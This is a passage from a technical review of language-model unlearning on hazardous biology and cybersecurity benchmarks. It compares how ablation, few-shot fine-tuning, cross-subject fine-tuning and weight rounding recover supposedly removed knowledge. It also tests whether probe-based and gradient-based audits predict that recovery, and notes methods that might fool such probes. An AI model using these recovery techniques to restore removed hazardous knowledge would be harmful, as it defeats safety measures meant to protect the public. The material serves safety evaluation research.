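|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 26.8% | 29.7% | 26.5% | 26.2% | 39.8% | 38.8% | 48.3% |
| Logit lens, last layer | 26.8% | 28.0% | 25.8% | 26.6% | 30.2% | 34.6% | 45.2% |
| Fine-tuning on 5 forget-set examples | 59.0% | 25.3% | 29.1% | 44.8% | 63.8% | 58.1% | 61.5% |
| Ablation | 62.8% | 62.8% | 63.8% | 62.5% | 54.4% | 50.7% | 60.6% |
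| Pruning | 57.2% | 56.1% | 49.9% | 47.6% | 54.0% | 51.8% | 53.6% |

The lens figures in the table carry little information because they come from the last layer, where the lens just gives the model's own answer. For RAb with the truth vector, the lens figure is nearly ten points lower than the ordinary score, presumably because the lens prompts include an extra instruction. Dang and colleagues also applied the lens at every layer. They recovered nothing from any layer of the RAd models, as with RMU, but recovered some answers from the middle layers of the RAb models.

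Ablation brought all four RAd models within 1.4 points of the original score. This is expected, because RAd adds the same vector to every hazardous activation and is otherwise meant to change nothing, and subtracting an average can undo that kind of damage.

Fine-tuning did much worse on some of the other unlearning methods. Fine-tuning on five examples restored most of the lost accuracy in the random-vector model but none of it in the truth model, where MMLU also dropped from 54.9% to 47.4%. A tester relying on that run would have concluded that the knowledge was gone, even though the same model scored 62.8% after ablation. Fine-tuning failed because it used too few examples. When Dang and colleagues used more, it recovered the knowledge fully.

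Fine-tuning beat ablation every time on the RAb models. Dang and colleagues don't analyse this, but the formula suggests a reason. The size and sign of RAb's shift depend on each text's own component along $\mathbf{w}$. If $c = 50$ and two texts have components of 0.3 and −0.3, the shifts are −15 and +15, which average to zero. A difference in means would then miss the change entirely, although each activation has moved a long way. The shifts for real texts won't cancel exactly, but partial cancellation would still give the tester a poor estimate of the direction.

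The same paper contains a result that bears on the controls in the course project. Dang and colleagues prove that for a random unit vector $\mathbf{u}$ in $d$ dimensions and a fixed unit vector $\mathbf{w}$,

$$P\left(|\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{w}| > \epsilon\right) \le 2\exp\left(-\frac{(d-1)\,\epsilon^2}{2}\right).$$

With $d = 4{,}096$, as in Llama-3-8B, the chance that a random direction has a cosine similarity above 0.1 with any given direction is less than one in a hundred million. Ablating random directions will therefore almost never remove anything important, so it is no surprise that it restored nothing. This result rules out only the possibility that ablation raises scores regardless of direction. The matched control, built from data in the same way as the real direction, is a more demanding comparison, and ablating it didn't restore much either.

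### Recovery from one subject to another

The RAd and RAb models had unlearned biology and cybersecurity together, so Dang and colleagues could compute an attack from one subject and test it on the other. On the RAd models, ablating a direction computed from cybersecurity questions raised biology accuracy to between 62.1% and 64.1%. Ablating a biology direction raised cybersecurity accuracy from about 26% to between 40.1% and 42.3%, while the original model scored 43.3%.

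Fine-tuning on one subject also raised the score on another in at least one RAd model. Fine-tuning the random-vector model on five cybersecurity examples raised its biology score from 26.8% to 58.1%, almost as much as fine-tuning on five biology examples did. The other three RAd models stayed at 34.3% or below.

These results are stronger evidence than most against the objection that fine-tuning retaught the model, because pages from a code-hosting site don't contain facts about pathogens. They also show that the unlearning depended little on the subject. RAd seems to have hidden knowledge of both subjects with one shared vector, and removing that vector for either subject exposed both.

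### Why unrelated text worked in some studies and not in others

Dang and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on text unrelated to either subject, using between 5 and 1,000 examples from WikiText articles, but this didn't restore the forgotten knowledge. By contrast, fine-tuning on arithmetic had restored 92% of what RMU hid in Llama, and according to the abstract of the Zephyr study, training on ten unrelated examples recovers most unlearned capabilities.

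Part of the conflict is only about what counts as "unrelated". The ten examples behind Łucki and colleagues' biology figures came from harmless biology. Dang and colleagues class such text as related to the forget set, and it also worked in their experiments. Che and colleagues used harmless biology too, in their single-step attack. The remaining disagreement is between the results with WikiText and those with arithmetic.

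The most likely cause is that WikiText was the retain set in Dang and colleagues' unlearning runs. The retain loss had already trained the models to process Wikipedia articles as the original did, so a model that sees more of them has few errors to correct, and nothing in the text sets off the mechanism that spoils hazardous prompts. Some of the vocabulary in harmless biology probably does set it off, and gradient descent can then lower the loss by weakening the mechanism. Arithmetic, like WikiText, shouldn't set it off, but learning to solve problems in a new format changes the weights more. MMLU scores fell by three to six points in the two RMU models after training on arithmetic, which is consistent with a larger change in the weights. However, O'Brien and colleagues' circuit-broken models did recover after training on WikiText, so the choice of text can't be the only cause.

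The other possible explanation is the training budget. Dang and colleagues' largest run made three passes over its data at one example per step, for a total of 3,000 small LoRA updates, all at one learning rate. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027) used more data in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, a benchmark study of twelve methods. They fine-tuned unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on arithmetic, film-review sentiment or sentence-pair inference for 250 steps of 32 examples, or 8,000 examples in total. This generally weakened the unlearning, though not as much as fine-tuning on 400 examples from the forget set did. Unrelated text seems to have the same effect as related text, but more slowly. Fine-tuning a RAd model on the arithmetic data for the same number of steps as on WikiText would show how much of the difference is due to each cause.

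Fan and colleagues' results are also a reason not to rank methods by a single attack. Their NPO model resisted unrelated fine-tuning less well than their RMU model, measured by multiple-choice accuracy. The order was reversed in the course project, which used the same base model and some of the same data. There, RMU recovered almost completely and NPO only by half. The two studies used different checkpoints and probably different training settings, and either difference could have reversed the order.

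ILU-RMU may have resisted fine-tuning on arithmetic better because its own training used the same data. Fan and colleagues computed the invariance penalty on GSM8K when they added it to NPO. If the ILU checkpoints were trained the same way, the course project attacked ILU-RMU with the data it had been trained to resist, and other data might have recovered more than 57.8%.

Rounding a model's weights changes it without any training text. Fan and colleagues stored unlearned models with four bits per weight, as people do to save memory. On a benchmark built from the Harry Potter books, this raised an NPO model's score on forgotten content from 2.1 to 30.3. The scores of NPO and RMU models that had unlearned WMDP stayed within a point of 27%. Rounding can only undo changes small enough to round away, so the test takes little compute but will miss a lot of retained knowledge.

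### What a recovered multiple-choice score shows

Nearly all these recoveries are measured by multiple-choice accuracy, and WMDP's answers can be guessed. O'Brien and colleagues' shortcut questions, which models can answer from the options alone, make up 32% of the biology set. An attack that restores only a model's ability to pick the most plausible-looking option will raise its score without restoring any knowledge of biology.

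The author of the course project looked at what the models wrote. For a sample of questions that flipped to the right answer after ablation, the author checked whether the accompanying text supported it. As a comparison, the author did the same for questions that the model had answered correctly all along:

| Sample | Reasoning supports the answer | Text doesn't support it | Text contradicts it or is incoherent |
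|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, flipped to correct | 40% | 23% | 37% |
| RMU, correct throughout | 63% | 0% | 37% |
| ILU-RMU, flipped to correct | 47% | 10% | 43% |
| ILU-RMU, correct throughout | 60% | 10% | 30% |

The recovered answers should be compared with the second and fourth rows, not with 100%. Even on questions that the RMU model never stopped getting right, it contradicted itself 37% of the time, compared with about 7% for the original Llama. So much of the bad reasoning that makes more than half of the recovery look spurious comes from the damage to the model, not from the recovery. All the percentages are also consistent with samples of only 30 answers per group, which is small enough that the gap between 40% and 63% could be chance.

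Guessing accounts for another part. Suppose a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest at random. Its accuracy is then

$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{4}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{4a-1}{3}.$$

For the RMU model after ablation, $a = 0.539$ and $k$ is about 0.385. The model answers 38.5% of the questions from knowledge and gets another 15.4% right by luck, so even if the recovery is real, about 29% of its correct answers have no sound reasoning behind them. Random guessing doesn't distort the recovery fraction, because it shrinks every difference between two scores to three quarters of the difference in $k$. Measured in $k$, the RMU model still regains 57%. Shortcuts can distort the fraction, because they let a model without the knowledge get more than one in four questions right.

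Fan and colleagues scored written answers on a larger scale. They showed each model two examples of the format, let it answer in its own words, and used a separate language model to judge whether the reply implied the correct answer. The entailment score, which is the share of replies that did, was 0.70 for the original Llama, 0.16 for RMU, 0.02 for NPO and 0.38 for ELM. A larger judging model and GPT-4o-mini ranked the models in much the same order.

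RMU and NPO look alike on multiple-choice questions, but their written answers show that they fail differently. Both models chose the wrong letter on one WMDP question. When asked to write an answer, the NPO model repeated a meaningless username-like string, while the RMU model produced English words that made no sense together. Their logits also differed. NPO had greatly lowered the logits for all four letters, so its choice among them was close to arbitrary, whereas RMU had kept them near their original level but changed their order.

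A low entailment score is therefore no better proof of removal than a low letter score. NPO's 0.02 is partly due to the model having trouble writing anything, and its scores for following instructions and arithmetic fell much further than its multiple-choice scores. A model trained to refuse will also score low, because "I don't know" doesn't imply the correct answer, even if the weights still contain the knowledge. Guessing gets 25% on four options, but nobody knows what entailment score a fluent model without the knowledge would get.

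Written answers are more useful after an attack, when the tester wants to know whether a gain is real. A model can pick B because it looks better than the other options, but it has no options to compare when it must state the fact in its own words. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, relearning on the forget set and fine-tuning on unrelated tasks each raised entailment scores as well as letter accuracy.

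## Whether internal measurements predict what attacks recover

In the RMU version of Zephyr, probes and the logit lens found no answers, yet fine-tuning and ablation recovered them. An internal measurement that finds no answers could still be useful if it were reliably higher in models whose knowledge later returns. A developer could then screen many unlearned models with little compute and attack only those with high measurements. In *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing* (2022), Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz used probe accuracies to predict how well language models would do after fine-tuning on ordinary language tasks. Those models had not unlearned anything, so the study couldn't show whether a probe predicts the return of suppressed knowledge.

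### Residual knowledge

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, run the same texts through the original and the unlearned model and compare the activations. They want to know how well the activations reveal whether a text belongs to the forget set. Let $Y$ be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and let $B$ and $U$ be its activations in the original and the unlearned model. The information that each model's activations carry about $Y$ has two parts:

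$$I(Y;B) = I^B_{\text{uniq}} + I_\cap, \qquad I(Y;U) = I^U_{\text{uniq}} + I_\cap$$

The shared part, $I_\cap$, is what Goel and colleagues call residual knowledge. They call $I^B_{\text{uniq}}$, which only the original's activations carry, unlearned knowledge.

To estimate the shared part, they train two logistic-regression probes on final-layer activations, $f_1$ for the original model and $f_2$ for the unlearned one. The probes must predict $Y$ as well as they can while giving the same prediction for each text:

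$$I_\cap = H(Y) - \min_{f_1, f_2} \tfrac{1}{2}\left[H_{f_1}(Y \mid B) + H_{f_2}(Y \mid U)\right] \quad \text{subject to } f_1(B) = f_2(U)$$

$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ before seeing any activations. The other two terms are the probes' cross-entropies, which are low when a probe gives the right answer a high probability. In practice, training penalises disagreement between the probes instead of forbidding it. If half the texts come from the forget set, $H(Y)$ is 1 bit, and two agreeing probes with an average cross-entropy of 0.59 bits give a residual knowledge of 0.41 bits.

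That was the value for gradient ascent on an 8B Llama model that had unlearned invented authors from TOFU. The other methods left less (SimNPO is a variant of NPO that doesn't use the original model's probabilities):

| | Gradient ascent | Gradient difference | NPO | SimNPO | RMU | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned knowledge (bits) | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.81 | – |
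| Residual knowledge (bits) | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.002 |
| Sum | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.89 | – |

The retrained model is a good control, and its near-zero score suggests that the wording of the texts doesn't give $Y$ away.

Each sum should equal $I(Y;B)$ by the first equation. That quantity depends only on the original model, so it can't change with the unlearning method. The sums differ by up to 0.26 bits, three times RMU's residual, so the estimates must be rough.

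Probes can also detect something other than what an attacker wants. Suppose a model has lost every fact about an author but refuses to answer whenever the name comes up. Its activations would clearly show that a text belongs to the forget set. The original model's activations also show this, so the two probes could agree and indicate high residual knowledge even though no facts remain.

### How well residual knowledge tracks attacks

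Goel and colleagues then attacked their models with Łucki and colleagues' code, by fine-tuning on a few harmless examples and by direction ablation, which they call orthogonalization. For comparison they used Min-K%++, a method that judges from a text's least likely tokens whether a model trained on it. These are the reported correlations with attack success:

| Model family | Attack | Min-K%++ | Residual knowledge |
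|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Fine-tuning | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Llama | Ablation | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Gemma | Fine-tuning | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| Gemma | Ablation | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Qwen | Fine-tuning | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Qwen | Ablation | 0.38 | 0.51 |

Residual knowledge did better than Min-K%++ in all six comparisons, and it tracked fine-tuning more closely than ablation in all three families, so it probably carries some signal about what attacks recover.

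It is hard to say how much internal measurements predict what attacks recover, because Goel and colleagues don't state how many unlearned models each number is based on. All the correlations are marked as significant at the 5% level or better. A plain correlation of 0.24 needs about 68 independent data points to reach that level, but five methods, two benchmarks and two sizes of Llama would give only 20 models. Goel and colleagues may have counted repeated runs separately. The numbers also may not be plain correlations, since they are described as regression coefficients in the text but as correlations in the table's caption.

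In this audit on TOFU, RMU has the lowest residual knowledge of the five methods in every family, which Goel and colleagues take as a sign that it comes closer to irreversible removal. But RMU was the easiest of three methods to reverse on Zephyr and WMDP, so the TOFU ranking would have been misleading for hazardous biology. The benchmarks differ, and TOFU's late-learned facts may behave differently.

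Goel and colleagues also suggest that residual knowledge near zero could serve as a certificate of unlearning, but this conflicts with their statement that the estimator gives a lower bound on the shared information. A high value is therefore a warning, but a low value may only mean that two linear probes on one layer missed something.

They also turn the two probes into a score for single questions. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that the probes give to "forget set", the score is

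$$\text{Risk} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_1 + p_2)\,(1 - |p_1 - p_2|).$$

A question with probabilities of 0.92 and 0.85 scores 0.82, and one with 0.95 and 0.17 scores only 0.12. When the RMU model declined to answer high-risk questions, its outputs came closer to those of a retrained model, raising its forget quality from 0.72 to 0.83. Declining when the model's next-token predictions were uncertain raised it only to 0.77. The score is therefore useful as a filter, but showing that it predicts recovery would require checking whether fine-tuning brings back the answers to high-risk questions in particular.

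### TRIAGE and the sensitivity of the weights

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, use gradients instead of activations. Their main measure, Concept Fisher (CoFi), starts from how sensitive a model's loss $\mathcal{L}$ on a collection of texts $C$ is to each weight $\theta_i$:

$$\hat{F}_i(C;\theta) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C}\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x;\theta)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

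The CoFi shift is the relative change in this whole list of sensitivities between the original weights $\theta$ and the unlearned weights $\theta'$:

$$\Delta\text{CoFi}(C) = \frac{\lVert \hat{F}(C;\theta) - \hat{F}(C;\theta') \rVert}{\lVert \hat{F}(C;\theta) \rVert} \times 100\%$$

For a model with only two weights, sensitivities of (3, 4) before unlearning and (3, 3.5) after would give a shift of 0.5/5, or 10%. The measure involves no questions or answers. Ataee and Triantafillou say that a large shift shows that something changed, but not whether the knowledge is gone.

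They compute the shift on the forget set, on related harmless text and on WikiText. They class the update as having done nothing if all three shifts are below 1.5%. They class the model as globally destroyed if the WikiText shift is above 1% and is at least three quarters of the larger of the other two.

Their relearning attack trained 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B on 50 forget-set documents, five times over, with the same settings for every model. In the table, accuracy is the average of WMDP biology and cybersecurity, in percentage points, and the losses follow from the scores that Ataee and Triantafillou report before and after unlearning:

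| Method | CoFi shift, forget set | CoFi shift, WikiText | Accuracy lost | Accuracy regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive-RMU | 6.43% | 0.50% | 30.8 | 30.2 |
| RMU | 7.05% | 0.24% | 27.6 | 27.4 |
| SimNPO | 6.56% | 2.20% | 18.3 | 17.3 |
| NPO | 6.06% | 1.85% | 16.8 | 15.9 |
| DPO | 7.60% | 0.22% | 5.3 | 5.9 |
| ATU, RSV, Obliviate | 0.08% or less | 0.93% or less | About 0 | About 0 |
| LoKU+FILA | 14.21% | 12.20% | 33.6 | 1.2 |
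| Gradient ascent | 4.17% | 15.26% | 31.4 | 0.0 |
| Gradient difference | 2.81% | 11.40% | 31.4 | 0.2 |

Across all 11 models, the forget-set shift and the regained accuracy have a Spearman rank correlation of 0.65 (p = 0.030). Among the eight models that weren't destroyed, the Pearson correlation is 0.76 (p = 0.028).

The last two columns show that every working model that had unlearned something regained about 95% or more of the accuracy it had lost. Accuracy lost and accuracy regained therefore correlate at about 0.999 among these eight models. Two ordinary benchmark runs before the attack would have predicted its result far better than CoFi did.

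Three of the eight models had also lost nothing, so they had nothing to regain. Their points sit near zero on both scales and produce the positive correlation. Among the other five, the correlation between CoFi and regained accuracy is −0.42, mostly because DPO has the largest shift and regained the least. Five points are too few to conclude that the relationship is negative. But the experiment can't show that CoFi predicts how durable unlearning is, because durability hardly varied among the models that still worked.

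The results for Qwen3-32B are worse for CoFi. NPO, SimNPO and DPO shifted the forget-set sensitivities by 9% to 10%, more than in any of the five working Llama models in the table, but the Qwen models regained at most 0.2 points. Their WMDP accuracy had never fallen. The largest recovery on Qwen was 6.0 points, for an Adaptive-RMU model with a shift of 0.83%. TRIAGE classes the unlearning in that model as having had no effect.

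### Telling resistance from collapse

CoFi's WikiText shift is more useful for recognising a broken model. The last three models in the table regained almost nothing, but their WikiText shifts of 11% to 15% are a sign of general damage. Their accuracy on general MMLU questions had also fallen, from 65.7% to between 24% and 27%, which is about chance. MMLU alone would have shown this damage, so CoFi confirms it here but adds little.

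Collapse also doesn't imply that the knowledge is gone. On Zephyr, gradient ascent left the model at chance on both WMDP and general questions, and TRIAGE classes it as globally destroyed. The same short attack still restored 16.5 of the 30 points the model had lost on WMDP. A large WikiText shift is therefore a reason not to count a failed attack as evidence either way.

### Which directions fine-tuning reverses

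A correlation would be easier to trust if its mechanism were known. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* proposes a mechanism based on the principal components of Llama-3.1-8B's MLP activations on the forget set. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variance, and many minor ones accounted for the rest.

For each component $\mathbf{v}_k$, the study measured how much of the change made by unlearning a fine-tuning attack undid:

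$$\text{Recovery}_k = \frac{(h_u - h_r)\cdot \mathbf{v}_k}{(h_u - h_o)\cdot \mathbf{v}_k}$$

Here $h_o$, $h_u$ and $h_r$ are the activations in the original, unlearned and fine-tuned models. If unlearning moves an activation from 10 to 2 along some component and fine-tuning moves it back to 9, fine-tuning has recovered 7/8 of the change. Unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, and fine-tuning often reversed more than 90% of that change. The minor components changed less and recovered less.

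The explanation is that many texts share the dominant directions. Almost any related training text pushes the model back along them, while pushes along minor directions differ from text to text and tend to cancel. A simplified analysis, which treats training as approximately linear, gives

$$\text{Recovery}_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T},$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along the component, $T$ is the number of fine-tuning steps and $c$ is a constant. If ten steps undo 90% of the change along one component, they undo only about 2% along a component with a hundredth of the variance, which would need 1,000 steps to reach 90%.

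This suggests a forecast that a tester could make before any attack: the more an unlearning method changes the dominant components, the faster fine-tuning should reverse it. The study tested the idea by intervening. Its method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the mean direction and the top few components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, so that training acts mainly on the rest. It can be combined with Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), which filters dominant components out of the gradients. Accuracy on the held-out facts after Deeb and Roger's attack was:

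| Unlearning method | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP biology | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no attack | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| RMU | 54.6% | 49.8% | 64.3% |
| RMU with MCU | 53.9% | 48.7% | 54.9% |
| RMU with CIR | 50.5% | 47.6% | 37.4% |
| RMU with CIR and MCU | 43.3% | 39.5% | 33.7% |

On WMDP, MCU alone barely helped, lowering accuracy after the attack by about one point. It made a clear difference there only when added to CIR. If the choice of components were the main reason unlearning is fragile, MCU alone should have helped more.

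The best evidence for the mechanism comes from a comparison using a different loss, again combined with CIR, that pushes MLP outputs to right angles with the original ones. Removing the top 32 directions left cybersecurity accuracy at 31.6% after the attack, compared with 37.2% when none were removed. Removing 32 middle components or 32 random directions made little difference (36.9% and 37.6%). It therefore matters which directions the loss ignores, not just how many. The method is also sensitive to the number removed. On biology, removing two directions left accuracy at 36.7% after the attack, worse than the 29.7% without MCU, whereas removing four gave 24.3%.

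The formula describes how slowly an attack reverses a change, but knowledge can still be in the weights even if the reversal is slow. A failed short attack is therefore weaker evidence of removal for a model trained with MCU than for an ordinary one. The study does argue that even long attacks can't reliably rebuild the minor components, but that concerns recovery through fine-tuning and doesn't show what the weights contain.

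### From a correlation to a verdict on one model

Even a sound correlation across models can give predictions that are far off for a single model. The highest value that Goel and colleagues report is 0.71, for fine-tuning on Qwen. If this is an ordinary correlation, residual knowledge explains about half the variance in attack success. If attack success had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across models, knowing a model's residual knowledge would reduce that only to about 14 points. A model with a predicted recovery of 10% could then have an actual recovery of 35%.

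The correlations are also uncertain. With only eight models, the standard 95% confidence interval around TRIAGE's 0.76 runs from about 0.12 to 0.95. Even this wide interval assumes that the models are independent, but all eight started from the same Llama model and several come from closely related methods, such as RMU and Adaptive-RMU or NPO and SimNPO. Goel and colleagues cover three model families but calculate a separate correlation within each. Neither study tests whether a rule fitted on some families works on another, which a developer with a new model would need to know.

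The measurement could also become less informative once developers train against it. Goel and colleagues suggest that future unlearning methods could minimise residual knowledge directly. Such a method could drive the score to zero by hiding forget-set membership from two linear probes, and the score would then be little help in predicting what fine-tuning could bring back. Patil and colleagues found a similar problem with their defences against the logit lens, where paraphrased questions still recovered facts that the lens no longer found.
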